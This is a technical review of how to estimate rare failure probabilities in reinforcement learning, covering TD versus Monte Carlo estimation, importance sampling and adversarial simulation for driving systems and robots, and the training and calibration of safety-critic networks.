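Cheng and Weare tested the theory on chains of 20, 40 and 80 states, where each step goes to a neighbouring state or stays put. The system tends to linger near either end and in the middle. To leave one of these regions, it has to cross a stretch of unlikely states, which becomes exponentially harder as the chain gets longer. Among other quantities, they estimated the probability of reaching the last state before the first, which is ρ if the last state is a failure and the first is a harmless end.

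The risk is lowest in the state next to the harmless end. Their formulas imply that estimating it with a relative error of 10% takes the following amounts of data. The TD figures assume one-step trajectories that start equally often in every state between the ends. The Monte Carlo figures assume that every episode starts in the state of interest.

| Number of states | Failure probability | Steps needed, TD | Steps needed, Monte Carlo |
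|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 in 120 | 100,000 | 170,000 |
| 40 | 1 in 4,200 | 470,000 | 7.7 million |
| 80 | 1 in 3.6 million | 2 million | 8.8 billion |

When failure is fairly common, the choice of method hardly matters, but at 80 states TD needs only about 1/4,000 as much data, and it also provides estimates for all the other states. Cheng and Weare checked that the large-sample theory holds for realistic amounts of data by repeating the TD estimate 30,000 times for each chain, with 10n³ trajectories each time. The errors matched the theory, and the relative variance grew more slowly than n³. They found the same pattern when they estimated the average time to reach either end.

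But TD still doesn't reduce the number of failures. In the 80-state chain, about 6,700 of its 2 million steps end in the failure state, while Monte Carlo reaches that state only about 100 times in 8.8 billion steps. Most of TD's failures are unnecessary, because a learner that controls its starting states could start much less often near the end of the chain, where failure is almost certain. On a real machine, though, even a small fraction of 6,700 failures would be too many.

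Trajectory length also matters. In a slower version of the 40-state chain, where each move was a fifth as likely, trajectories of about 30 steps gave the smallest error. One-step trajectories mostly recorded the system staying where it was. Very long ones usually ran to the end of the episode, so TD lost its advantage over Monte Carlo.

The choice of starting states mattered even more. When Cheng and Weare drew them in proportion to the time the system naturally spends in each state, TD's relative variance grew exponentially with n, as Monte Carlo's does. At 80 states, TD usually produced no estimate, even with 5.12 million trajectories. Each of the rarest states was a starting point only about 1.5 times on average, so most repetitions missed at least one of them, which left the equations without a unique solution. Cheng and Weare expect somewhat different results if the trajectories are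 pieces of one long run. Still, the experiment is a reason for caution about estimating a plant's risk from its ordinary operating records, because they contain very little about the states between normal operation and failure.

Cheng and Weare name two main limits of their theorems. The theorems apply to a finite table of states, not to continuous states or the neural networks that most modern agents use. They also apply only to least-squares TD, not to the slower kind of TD that updates after each step.

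### Beyond tables

The closest thing to a test with neural networks comes from chemistry. Weare and Dinner review methods for estimating the committor, the probability that a simulated molecule reaches a new state before it returns to the old one. This is ρ if we treat the new state as the failure and the old one as the harmless end. Molecules are a favourable case for TD because a computer can start them in almost any shape and a "failure" does no damage.

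Jeong and colleagues simulated the separation of two joined insulin molecules. They ran many 5-nanosecond simulations, 94 microseconds in total, starting from shapes found in earlier simulations. From these runs they estimated that the molecules separate about once every 100 milliseconds, which is roughly a thousand times the total simulated time. Ordinary simulations at this level of detail can't run long enough to check the estimate. The study used a table that grouped similar shapes into states.

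Another group trained neural networks with a form of TD on a small peptide that switches between a left-handed and a right-handed spiral. The networks learned from 6,910 runs of 20 nanoseconds each, and their estimates agreed closely with direct counts from 20 runs of 5 microseconds each. The short runs total about 138 microseconds and the long ones 100, so the experiment shows that a network can learn these probabilities from short runs, but not that it needs less data than direct counting. Weare and Dinner themselves call for comparisons of how much simulation the two approaches need for the same accuracy.

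TD is most efficient when many episodes start in rarely visited states, but this creates an unsolved problem for neural networks. The mismatch between these starting states and the states the system naturally visits can cause the runaway estimates that fixed-horizon methods avoid. This doesn't always happen, but Cheng and Weare's proof doesn't rule it out for networks. *Non-Asymptotic Convergence of Stochastic Iterative Algorithms* (2026) notes that even the general question of how much TD gains by learning from its own estimates remains hard to analyse, despite strong evidence from practice.

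Two other studies support collecting data where failures begin. Wang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Committor Functions via Deep Adaptive Sampling on Rare Transition Paths*, trained a second network to generate molecular shapes from the transition region, which made the estimated probabilities significantly more accurate. Pigeon, Stoltz and Lelièvre (2026), in *Approximating committor functions*, alternate between learning the probability and using it to find more rare paths. Importance sampling follows the same principle: it draws rare events more often and corrects for the oversampling afterwards.

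A neural network may also reduce TD's advantage, because it gives similar estimates to similar states however it is trained. Monte Carlo can then share data between paths that never meet. Bortkiewicz, Pałucki and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Is Temporal Difference Learning the Gold Standard for Stitching in RL?*, using a grid where an agent moves boxes to target positions. Agents trained on parts of a task had to combine what they had learned. TD did slightly better than Monte Carlo, but network size mattered much more. Moves in this task had no random outcomes and no mistake was irreversible, so the results are weak evidence about rare failures.

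TD has shown a clearer advantage in other studies. *Demonstration-Free Success-Probability Reward Learning for Generalist Robot Policies* (2026) trained networks with each method to estimate a robot's chance of completing a task. In one failed attempt, the Monte Carlo network gave fairly high estimates although the robot never grasped the object, while the TD network's estimates stayed low. In *Robust Real-Time Mortality Prediction in the Intensive Care Unit*, Frost, Li and Harris (2025) argue that TD may help with patients because their illnesses progress so differently that a network can easily memorise outcomes by accident. In their tests, TD predicted distant outcomes more accurately than standard training on final outcomes and generalised better to data from outside the training set.

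None of these comparisons measures relative error for a failure as rare as 1 in 10,000, and the usual scores for a network would hardly reflect such an error. *Nonparametric Reaction Coordinate Optimization with Histories* (2025) points out that rarely visited regions may contribute almost nothing to an average such as the mean squared error. If a network outputs zero for the first stage of the four-slip chain, its squared error there is only 0.00000001, although its relative error is 100%.

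## Making rare failures frequent in a simulator

A simulated crash does no damage, so a learner can go through many failures in a simulator. At natural failure rates, however, the simulator spends nearly all its computing time on safe episodes. Importance sampling makes the simulator produce failures more often, and then gives each one less weight.

Suppose a gust of wind that topples a robot occurs with probability 0.001, and the simulator produces it in half of all runs. Each run with a gust then has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, and each calm run has a weight of 0.999/0.5 = 1.998. To estimate the probability of a gust, the learner counts each run with a gust as 0.002 and each calm run as 0, then averages. The expected average is half of 0.002, or 0.001, which is the true probability. The variance of a single run falls from about 0.001 to 0.000001, so a relative error of 10% takes 100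 runs instead of about 100,000.

The weight of 1.998 has no effect here, because calm runs contribute zero. Such weights matter when an episode has several steps, because the weights of successive steps multiply. If the robot takes ten steps and the simulator produces a gust with probability 0.5 at each step, the few runs that reach the tenth step carry weights of about 500. The saving shrinks to about fivefold, and with thirteen steps the method is worse than ordinary simulation. The simulated event rate therefore needs careful tuning.

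### An algorithm that tunes the event rate

Frank, Mannor and Precup (2008), in *Reinforcement Learning in the Presence of Rare Events*, combine importance sampling with TD learning and tune the rate automatically. They split the behaviour of the environment into two parts. In state s, a rare event happens with a small probability ε(s), and the rare-event dynamics g then determine the next state s′. Otherwise, the normal dynamics f determine it. The normal dynamics depend on the agent's action, but the rare-event dynamics do not. The learner knows ε but not f or g, and it can tell the simulator to use a different event rate, ε̂(s), which starts at one half. Each step then goes as follows:

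1. The agent chooses an action by its fixed policy. The simulator produces a rare event with probability ε̂(s) and draws the next state from g, or otherwise from f.
2. The learner computes the weight w, which is ε/ε̂ after a rare event and (1 − ε)/(1 − ε̂) after a normal move.
3. It computes the weighted TD error, w[r + γV(s′)] − V(s), and moves V(s) by a fraction of it.
4. It updates one of two running averages. T(s) averages ε[r + γV(s′)] over rare events, and U(s) averages (1 − ε)[r + γV(s′)] over normal moves.
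5. It sets ε̂(s) to |T|/(|T| + |U|), within limits that keep the rate away from 0 and 1.

T is the part of the state's value that comes from rare events, and U is the rest. The simulator therefore produces rare events in proportion to their share of the value. The same rule works for risk if the failure cost replaces the reward. Suppose a gust topples the robot with probability 0.001, and the risk from the next state is 0.003 if no gust comes. Then T is 0.001, U is about 0.003, and the simulator should produce a gust a quarter of the time. At the last step before safety, U is zero, so the rate rises to its upper limit.

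Frank and colleagues proved that the value estimates converge, whether they are stored in a table or computed as a linear function of the state's features. They first tested the method on random decision processes with ten normal states and one rare-event state, which the agent entered with probability 0.001 per step. Entering it earned a reward of about 10,000, compared with about 1 for a normal move. They gave ordinary TD 2,300 steps for every step of the new method, enough for a 90% chance of at least one rare event. Over 70 runs, ordinary TD still had larger errors. The new method did about as well as an older algorithm that requires knowledge and control of every transition probability. The test favoured the new method because rare events contributed about ten times as much to the average reward as everything else.

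The second test was a telecommunications network that joined ten North American cities with nine links. The links formed a tree, so any broken link cut off some cities and incurred heavy penalties for undelivered traffic. Each link broke about once in four years, and each episode covered ten simulated years. The new method's estimates settled within 2,000 episodes. The ordinary TD estimates were still fluctuating widely by then, but they reached the same value in longer runs. The new method had raised the daily probability of a broken link to 0.155, so each link broke about every 54 days.

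### Failures that the agent causes

The algorithm relies on knowing the true event rate. If the designer enters half the true rate, the learner underestimates the contribution of rare events by half, however long the simulation runs. Such mistakes are easy to make. Frank and colleagues give the natural daily probability of a broken link as 0.00896, but nine links that each fail with probability 1/1,460 give about 0.0061. Weights based on the higher figure would count each broken link almost half as much again as they should. (Ordinary TD reached the same value in the end, so the discrepancy may be only in the text.)

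The simulator must also have a setting for the event rate, so someone must list the rare events beforehand. Any danger missing from the list stays as rare as it was.

A more serious limitation is that the event must not depend on the agent's action. Gusts, broken cables and market crashes meet this condition, but the agent itself causes many failures. A vessel may burst because the controller runs it too hot, and a car may hit a pedestrian because its software brakes too late. These failures belong to the normal dynamics f, so the algorithm does not make them more frequent. The event rate can easily be made to depend on the action in the mathematics, but the designer would then have to know the probability of a burst under each valve setting, which is close to what the learner is meant to estimate.

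The agent's behaviour also determines whether an outside event matters. In a master's thesis of the same title, Frank (2009) used the method to train an agent that designed the network itself, but the agent learned no faster than with a standard algorithm. It began by building far more links than it needed and pruned them later, so a broken link rarely stopped any traffic, and simulating more broken links taught it little.

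If the agent chooses its actions at random, the simulator can make its dangerous actions more frequent instead. *Data-Efficient Policy Evaluation Through Behavior Policy Search* (2017) adapts the agent's action probabilities to reduce the variance of value estimates. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (Yang, Mittal and colleagues, 2026) deals with rare events that arise from randomness in a model's own output. It alters the model's internal weights to make the event more likely, then corrects for the change. The method was tested on more than 300 events, some with a probability of one in a billion. These approaches help when an agent occasionally picks a bad action, but if it always picks a bad action in some rare situation, the simulator has to produce that situation to expose the failure.

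### Learning which environments to simulate

*OFFER* (Ciosek and Whiteson, 2017) removes the need for someone to list the rare events. Its simulator has adjustable settings, such as wind speed or friction, and the learner must discover which ones matter. After each simulated episode, the learner adjusts the policy to increase the expected return, using importance weights to correct for the altered settings. It also adjusts the probabilities of the settings to reduce the variance of the policy updates.

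One test used the mountain car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth to climb out of a valley. In 1% of episodes, the landscape was shifted and all penalties were 1,000 times as large. An ordinary learner improved in normal episodes but made almost no progress overall. OFFER did far better. It learned to simulate the rare landscape in about 80% of episodes, or 90% if the car couldn't tell which landscape it was in. It also succeeded when the rare event required two settings to coincide. In another task, a robot arm usually had plenty of room but occasionally stood close to a wall. OFFER learned to avoid the wall, while the ordinary learner failed to solve the task.

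OFFER still needs the natural probabilities of the settings to compute its weights. It also picks environments that are useful for improving the policy, which may not be the best ones for measuring how often the finished policy fails.

*Scalable Safety-Critical Policy Evaluation with Accelerated Rare Event Sampling* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2021) addresses that second problem with Accelerated Policy Evaluation (APE), which treats the environment as an adversary with its own policy. At a road junction, for example, the adversary drives the other car. The adversary learns to choose the moves that lead to failure, while TD learning with importance weights estimates the failure probability. Because the adversary chooses at every step, it can exploit mistakes in the agent's responses, so APE also finds some failures that the agent helps to cause.

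### Why the ideal simulator needs the answer

The best possible adversary would make every simulated run give exactly the right estimate, so the variance would be zero. It replaces the true probability of each move with

p*(x′ | x) = p(x′ | x) · ρ(x′) / ρ(x).

A move becomes more likely if it leads to a more dangerous state. In the two-state vessel, where the risk is 0.0217 at normal pressure and 0.217 at high pressure, this gives:

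| Move | True probability | Ideal probability | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal pressure to safe finish | 0.9 | 0 | none |
| Normal to high pressure | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 |
| High to normal pressure | 0.8 | 0.08 | 10 |
| High pressure to burst | 0.2 | 0.92 | 0.217 |

Every run now ends in a burst. If the pressure rises and the vessel bursts at once, the weight of the run is 0.1 × 0.217 = 0.0217. If the pressure returns to normal and rises again before the burst, the weight is still 0.1 × 10 × 0.1 × 0.217 = 0.0217, so any single run gives the exact risk.

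The formula requires ρ, which is the quantity the simulation is meant to estimate. To work out that the vessel should burst with probability 0.92, the designer must divide 0.2 by the risk at high pressure, which is not yet known. APE therefore starts with a rough estimate of ρ. The estimate improves the adversary, which produces more failures, which improve the estimate. Xu and colleagues prove that both converge to the correct values in the tabular case. Delecki, Katz and Kochenderfer (2024), in *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals*, call this circular dependence a chicken-and-egg problem. Their method gives some credit to near-failures throughout training, so it can learn even before it finds a real failure.

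Even an imperfect adversary can greatly reduce the number of simulator runs needed. *Safe Start* (2026) explains that, in favourable problems, good importance sampling makes this number grow with the logarithm of 1/ρ instead of with 1/ρ.

In the hardest test of APE, a car turned left across a junction at constant speed while the adversary drove another car. The true crash probability was 1.7 in a million. After about 1,000 episodes, three-quarters of episodes ended in a crash and the estimate had settled. Xu and colleagues compare this with the 1.76 million episodes that ordinary simulation would need for a 95% chance of seeing one crash. But over five training runs, APE's estimates had a standard deviation of 2.9 in a million, larger than the true probability, and were about 60% too high on average. Ordinary simulation would reach the same overall error in roughly 180,000 episodes, about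 180 times as many as APE used. For a simulated lunar lander that failed about once in 770 landings, ordinary simulation had only a third of APE's error.

A high crash rate in the simulator does not guarantee a good estimate either. At the same junction, an older adaptive method produced many crashes but estimated their probability at almost zero. Xu and colleagues suspect that it produced only a few kinds of crash. *Safe cross-entropy-based importance sampling for rare event simulations* (2025) describes the same problem in a case with three separate failure regions, where the search easily misses the third. Such errors are hard to detect. If a machine can fail in two equally likely ways and the simulator almost never produces the second, nearly every batch of runs will give the same estimate, about half the true risk.

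### Driving software and robots

Recent studies apply importance sampling to complete driving systems and learned robot policies. *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (Liu, Yan and colleagues, 2025) tested the open-source driving software Autoware.Universe in a simulated town where other cars made dangerous manoeuvres more often than real drivers do. About 3,500 laps gave an estimate of 3.01 crashes per 1,000 miles, about 1,000 times the human rate. Accelerated testing is hardly necessary for software that crashes every 330 miles, but it would be useful for software as safe as a human driver, which would crash about once in 330,000 miles. The test also exposed a software fault that the developers have since fixed. The car got stuck in a roundabout, but only when another car was in a particular position relative to it.

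*Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) reports that two such search methods found failures in a commercial self-driving truck system where ordinary simulation found none. Finding failures helps engineers repair the system, but it is easier than measuring how often failures occur.

*Policy-Level Recursive Self-Improvement for Embodied AI with a Criticality World Model* (He, Tian et al., 2026) trained a network to predict which bumps and dips would make a simulated four-legged robot fail, and used it to choose the terrain. The estimated failure rate, from about 120,000 weighted runs, was 3.58 in 10,000. These figures imply that ordinary simulation would have produced about 43 failures in that many runs, while this method produced at least 681, or about 16 times as many. If all failures had the same weight, the relative error of the estimate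 would fall from about 15% to 4%. The weights are unequal, so the real improvement is smaller.

They also ran 50 trials on a real robot arm that had to put a banana on a plate, choosing difficult starting positions more often. By a standard measure of how unequal the weights were, the trials were equivalent to only about 12 equally weighted ones, though they were more informative than that about failures. The estimated failure rate was 11.2%, with a 95% interval from 6.2% to 16.7%. If that interval is reliable, the method reduced the number of trials needed nearly threefold, since an interval that narrow would take about 140 ordinary trials. But He and colleagues calculated it by resampling the same 50 trials, so it can't account for a kind of failure that didn't occur in those trials. *Importance Sampling for Statistical Certification of Viable Initial Sets* (2026) notes that it is generally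 hard to know how far to trust weighted estimates from few simulations, and proposes bounds that hold for a limited number of runs.

### When the simulator is wrong

Importance weights correct for the dangers that the designer added to the simulator, but not for differences between the simulator and the world. With more runs, the estimate approaches the failure probability in the simulator, which may differ from the real one. Small errors in the simulator can also compound. In the earlier example of a robot that falls after four slips in a row, each slip had a probability of 0.1. If the simulated floor is slightly too rough and reduces that probability to 0.08, the estimated risk of a fall drops by 59%, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 24,000.

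*TeraSim* (2025), which describes the traffic simulator used for the Autoware test, states that its crash rates are accurate only if the simulated traffic is representative. Liu and colleagues checked the traffic by comparing the crash rate among simulated human drivers, 2.93 per million miles, with the rate from Michigan's crash records, 3.00. The rates are close, but the comparison involves only human drivers, who may react differently to a driverless car.

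*Simulating the Unseen* (2025) warns that simulators can match overall statistics and still miss the kinds of collision that kill people. One reason is that they usually vary physical conditions independently, whereas on real roads ice and poor visibility often occur together.

*On the Need for a Statistical Foundation in Scenario-Based Testing* (2025) proposes checking a simulator against road tests before relying on it. In its worked example, 17 of 500 road tests (3.4%) end in a near miss. An improved simulator gives a rate of 2.9%, within the chosen tolerance of two percentage points, and 50,000 further simulations give 2.83% with a standard error of 0.07 points. But the road tests leave the real rate uncertain by about 1.6 points either way. For a failure with a probability of 1 in 10,000, a two-point tolerance would be useless, and a tighter check would require observing many real failures.

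*Sim2Val* (2025) uses the simulator to get more information from real tests. It runs the real test scenarios in the simulator too, and if they are harder than average there, it lowers the estimated real-world failure rate. The real tests keep simulator errors from biasing the estimate, and the simulator reduces its variance as long as real and simulated outcomes are correlated. But when failures are very rare, a small set of real tests will usually contain none, so there is no observed correlation to use.

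## Neural networks that predict failure, and why they forget it

An agent that learns on a real robot sees few failures, and its policy keeps changing, whereas in a simulator a designer can hold the policy fixed and produce as many failures as are needed to estimate the risk. The robot's state may also consist of dozens of joint angles and speeds, or a camera image, and there are far too many such states to store an estimate for each in a table. Many current methods therefore train a safety critic, a neural network that takes a state and an action and outputs an estimate of the risk ρ(x, u).

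### Training a safety critic

The agent stores every move in a replay buffer, as a record of the state x, the action u, the next state x′ and a failure signal, which is 1 if the agent has failed and 0 otherwise. Nobody has to judge how close a safe state was to failure. The training procedure repeatedly draws a small batch of records and adjusts the network's weights to reduce the squared TD error. Srinivasan, Eysenbach and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to be Safe*, write this error as

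[ρ(x, u) − target]²,

where the target is 1 if x is a failure state and γ · ρ̄(x′, u′) otherwise. Here u′ is the action taken in the next state, and ρ̄ is the output of a target network, a copy of the critic whose weights lag behind. Without the copy, each adjustment would also shift the targets for the next one, and errors could feed on themselves. If the critic outputs 0.10 for a move, the copy outputs 0.30 for the next one and γ is 0.99, the target is 0.297, and training raises the first estimate towards it.

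A classifier is simpler. It learns from states labeled by whether a failure followed. Srinivasan and colleagues point out that a classifier trained on the safety of a single step learns nothing about later steps. The usual fix is to label each state by whether a failure came within the next k steps.

The choice between the two is much like the earlier one between TD and Monte Carlo. The classifier's labels are real outcomes, so errors in its own estimates can't spread through the targets. But it needs an unbroken record of the k steps after each state, and someone has to choose k. Its labels also depend on how the agent behaved while collecting the data.

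### Old data from a reckless policy

An agent usually starts by acting nearly at random, and the replay buffer keeps those early runs. Srinivasan and colleagues describe how even a cautious action can then look dangerous, because reckless actions followed it in the old data. Suppose a car that brakes before a bend now later crashes in 2% of runs, but did so in 40% when it was still driving at random. If half the stored runs come from each period, a classifier trained on them estimates the risk of braking at 21%. With a risk threshold of 5%, the agent would refuse to brake.

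TD learning can avoid most of this by ignoring the stored next action and drawing u′ from the current policy. The accuracy of this correction depends on the critic's estimate for u′, an action the agent may have hardly tried. Srinivasan and colleagues instead train the critic on fresh runs in which the critic has already screened out risky actions, so that a cautious action is followed by other cautious actions in training, as it will be later.

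The most obvious remedy is to delete the old runs. Unfortunately, they also contain most of the failures.

### Failures that fade from the data

*Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018; first version 2016) was the first paper to make forgetting central to safe reinforcement learning, though earlier work had studied forgetting in learning agents more generally. In a table, the entry for a state stays the same until the agent visits that state again. In a network, all states share the same weights, so training on safe states also changes the outputs for dangerous ones. Only repeated training on failures keeps those outputs stable, and a successful agent fails less and less often.

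Suppose an agent fails 100 times in its first 10,000 moves and then stops failing. After 10 million moves, a replay buffer that keeps every move holds one failure per 100,000 records, and only about one in 400 random batches of 256 records includes a failure. If the buffer keeps only the latest million moves, it holds no failures at all. The network's estimates for the dangerous states can then drift until the agent returns to them, fails, and has to learn to avoid them again. Lipton and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that has to hit a few pedestrians from time to time to remember that it shouldn't. A large penalty for failure doesn't prevent this forgetting, because the penalty leaves the buffer along with the failures.

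Their remedy is a second network, the fear model F, which estimates the probability of a failure within the next k steps. Whenever the agent fails, the last k states go into a danger buffer and the earlier states of that episode into a safe buffer. Half of every training batch comes from each buffer, so failures keep their place in the training data however rare they become. Keeping every danger state is affordable because there are so few of them. The agent then learns its ordinary values from the target

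r + max Q(x′, u′) − λF(x′),

where the fear factor λ sets the size of the penalty. The agent loses reward for approaching a failure, even if it no longer fails.

Such a penalty might worsen a policy that was already good. Lipton and colleagues bound the loss, assuming a perfect fear model and rewards between 0 and 1. If the best policy spends at most a fraction ε of its time in danger states, the policy learned with the penalty earns at most λε less per step on average than the best policy. This is because the penalty lowers the best policy's average reward by at most λε, and the policy that is best under the penalty must do at least as well as that. Removing the penalty cannot lower its average reward.

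With λ = 40 and ε = 0.001, the loss is at most 0.04 per step. But if the best policy spends a tenth of its time near danger (ε = 0.1), the bound is 4, which is uninformative when rewards can't exceed 1. Lipton and colleagues' example of a robot barber may be such a task, since the robot's reward rises with the closeness of the shave until it cuts the customer. A second theorem shows that the extra loss from an imperfect fear model shrinks as the number of training examples grows.

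The first test was a toy problem called Adventure Seeker. A player on a hill moves left or right in small, slightly random steps, gets more reward the higher it stands, and falls off if it goes past the top. The simple rule "go left above a certain height" solves the problem. A standard deep Q-network (DQN), which is Q-learning with a neural network, quickly found a good policy, but with further training it learned to always move right, over the edge. All the agents with a fear model stopped falling within 14 runs.

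The second test was Cart-Pole, in which a moving cart balances a pole. DQN settled into a constant rate of failures. With a fear model that predicted failure only a few steps ahead, some agents survived for millions of steps while others kept failing. In the bad runs, the model's output rose above zero only in the last five moves, too late to prevent the fall. The agents did much better when the model predicted failure up to 20 steps ahead (k = 20). In the more successful runs, its output was often between 0.1 and 0.5, which gave the agent a signal of mild danger as well as certain failure. Lipton and colleagues also tried replaying failures more often to an ordinary DQN, but this didn't help, apparently because the agent also needed some memory of what led up to the fall.

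On three Atari games, where losing a life counted as a failure, the results were more mixed. In Asteroids, the fear model raised scores and reduced deaths. In Seaquest, scores rose but the death rate stayed about the same. The largest gain was in Freeway, where a chicken has to cross a busy road. DQN never scored in a few thousand episodes, while the agent with a fear model learned quickly. This is weak evidence about forgetting, since DQN had no good policy to forget. The fear model probably helped by giving useful feedback before the first successful crossing.

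Later work kept the separate network, the signal that marks only failures and, in some cases, the separate store of failures, but it mostly replaced the penalty. Current methods tend to use the estimated probability of failure to limit what the agent may do, and a user can at least try to relate that limit to a risk threshold.

### Estimates that err towards danger

A network also outputs a number for actions the agent has never tried. If that number is too low, the agent may discover the mistake by failing. Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, therefore train the critic to overestimate risk. Their loss is

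α · (average estimate for stored actions − average estimate for the current policy's actions) + ½ · (TD error)².

The second term is the usual one. Training reduces the whole loss, so the first term raises estimates for the actions the policy now prefers and lowers them for the actions in the buffer. These effects cancel where the two sets of actions are the same, but estimates rise overall for actions that the policy favours and the buffer hardly contains. The idea comes from conservative Q-learning, which uses the opposite sign to keep estimates of reward low.

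For a table, one can work out the effect exactly. The estimate settles at

target + α · (π(u)/β(u) − 1),

where π(u) is the probability that the current policy takes action u, and β(u) is that action's share of the stored data. Suppose a controller used a new valve setting in 20% of its stored moves at high pressure and the usual setting in the other 80%, but its policy now chooses the new setting 40% of the time. With α = 0.05, the estimated risk of the new setting rises by 0.05, while that of the usual setting falls by 0.0125. Averaged over the policy's choices, the critic overestimates the risk by 0.0125. It can still underestimate the risk of an action that the agent now takes less often than before, so the pessimism holds on average and not for every action.

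The critic then supplies the risk estimate for a Lagrange multiplier and screens each action before the agent carries it out. The agent may take an action only if its estimated risk is at most (1 − γ) times the gap between the threshold ω and the failure rate in the previous round of training. This limit is very strict, at only 0.02% when γ = 0.99, the threshold is 3% and the recent failure rate is 1%. If none of 100 candidate actions passes, the agent takes the one with the lowest estimated risk.

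Bharadhwaj and colleagues prove that after each policy update, with high probability,

ρ(new policy) ≤ ω + ζ − Δ/(1 − γ) + √(2δ) · γ · A/(1 − γ)².

- ζ is the sampling error in the measured failure rate, which shrinks with more data.
- Δ is the average amount by which the critic overestimates the risk of the new policy's actions.
- δ caps how much the policy may change in one update.
- A is the largest amount, in any state, by which one step under the new policy changes the risk.

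A more pessimistic critic lowers the bound, and larger policy changes raise it. With the experiments' settings of γ = 0.99 and δ = 0.01, and the value of 2 that the proof allows for A, the last term is about 2,800, although a probability can't exceed 1. To cancel that term, the critic would have to overestimate the risk by about 28, but Bharadhwaj and colleagues cap its output at 1. The theorem explains why small updates and pessimism should help, but it doesn't guarantee any particular failure rate in these experiments.

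Another theorem limits the total number of failures during training. If the threshold at training step t shrinks in proportion to 1/√t, the total grows at most in proportion to √t. Training for a hundred times as many steps would then allow about ten times as many failures.

They tested the method on five simulated tasks:

- A point-like agent crosses a maze with traps, and dies after spending too long in them.
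- A car with more complex dynamics does the same.
- A robot arm pushes an upright block to a goal without toppling it.
- The arm pushes a block without letting it leave a marked area.
- A four-legged robot walks without falling, starting from a controller that can already stand.

The comparisons included a standard algorithm without safety measures, the same algorithm with a penalty of 10 per failure, an established method for limiting total cost, and a safety critic built from 20 networks without the pessimistic term. Failure rates during training were up to 50% lower than with earlier safe-exploration methods, and task rewards were similar or better. Two of the other methods also came close to zero failures, but much later, so the gain was mostly early in training, which is the part that matters on a real machine.

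Even with the threshold at zero, the agent failed quite a few times. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute this mainly to the critic's errors early in training, which their theory doesn't capture precisely. They add that the cap of 100 candidate actions breaks the guarantee during this period, since the agent must act even if every candidate looks too risky. Without a cap, a very pessimistic critic could stop the agent from acting. The average failure rate fell below the chosen threshold after about 500 episodes. In the car task, starting the buffer with 1,000 records that people had marked as safe or unsafe reduced the failures considerably.

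The pessimistic term may also partly protect against forgetting. If the policy drifts back towards an action that has become rare in the buffer, the estimated risk of that action rises before the agent tries it. But the term compares actions only in states that the buffer still contains, so it can't help in dangerous states that are no longer in it.

### A warning that leaves time to act

*Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (Ju, Peters and Arenz, 2026) again uses a fixed-horizon classifier and separate buffers. Its critic estimates the probability that a four-legged robot will stay up for the next H steps. The robot learns in simulation, with random pushes, sensor noise and delays, and the critic learns from the same runs. States followed by a fall within H steps go into the unsafe buffer, and the rest go into the safe one. Each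 training batch takes 80% of its examples from the unsafe buffer, so old kinds of fall stay in the data after the robot has stopped falling that way. Unsafe examples count for 5% less with each further step before the fall, because the robot may have been fine at that point and slipped afterwards.

Two further terms in the loss make the score change gradually. One discourages sudden drops in predicted safety while the robot is safe, and discourages increases in predicted safety when a fall is coming. The other penalises large changes in the output caused by tiny changes in the state.

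Five networks with different starting weights learn the same task. The combined estimate is the average of the two most pessimistic predictions, which is the CVaR at the 40% level. If the networks predict chances of staying up of 0.95, 0.93, 0.90, 0.70 and 0.60, the combined estimate is 0.65, compared with a mean of about 0.82. Their predictions tend to differ more in unfamiliar situations, so the estimate becomes more cautious there.

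Ju and colleagues compared this critic with their own version of SafeFall, a 2025 method that predicts falls in humanoid robots. In SafeFall's training data, the first two-thirds of a run is labeled safe, the last tenth of a second unsafe, and the rest ambiguous. They tested both predictors on a four-legged robot, using stronger pushes than in training and a controller that ran at 50 steps per second.

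| | New critic, flat ground | SafeFall, flat ground | New critic, uneven ground | SafeFall, uneven ground |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average warning before a fall | 30 steps (0.60 s) | 12 steps (0.24 s) | 25 steps (0.50 s) | 17 steps (0.34 s) |
| Falls missed | 8.0% | 16.8% | 17.6% | 24.8% |
| False alarms | 7.4% | 1.6% | 6.1% | 1.3% |
| Accuracy | 62% | 62% | 58% | 55% |

The new critic gave earlier warnings and missed fewer falls, but it raised more than four times as many false alarms. The accuracy figures are puzzling. A predictor that misses 8% of falls and raises a false alarm in 7% of safe runs should be right about 92% of the time, not 62%. Perhaps the measures count runs differently, but the error rates deserve some caution until the discrepancy is explained.

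SafeFall's output tended to stay near "safe" and then drop sharply just before the fall. That may be enough for its original purpose, which is to switch to a controller that makes the robot fall with less damage. But it is of little use for preventing the fall, because by then the robot may be beyond recovery, as the pole was in the last five moves of Cart-Pole. The flat score before the drop also gives the agent no guidance. If two actions both have an estimated risk of 1%, the agent can't tell that one of them leads towards a stumble. When the score does change, the agent has to make a large, sudden correction, which can exceed the limits of the motors or unbalance the robot further.

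The true failure probability has no such delay. If a push makes a fall unavoidable, ρ rises to 1 at the moment of the push, however long the robot takes to reach the ground. A late jump in the estimate comes from the labels or the training, and a longer horizon can partly remove it. Ju and colleagues tried horizons of 1, 10, 25 and 50 steps, using the critic to correct the robot's actions. With a 1-step horizon, the critic missed developing falls. The 50-step horizon was harder to learn and made the robot overcautious on unfamiliar ground, which lowered its return and sometimes its success rate. They recommend 25 steps, or half a second, although their list of settings gives 5. Under strong pushes, the robot stayed up more often with the critic's corrections than with SafeFall's predictor, and about as often when the disturbance was noise in its own actions.

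### Whether a predicted 5% means 5%

A critic's estimate needs to be calibrated before the user can compare it with ω. *How Safe Will I Be Given What I Saw?* (Mao, Umasudhan and Ruchkin, 2025) defines calibration to mean that events with a predicted probability p should occur in about a fraction p of cases. Jang and colleagues complain that many learned safety critics output scores with no such link to the actual probability.

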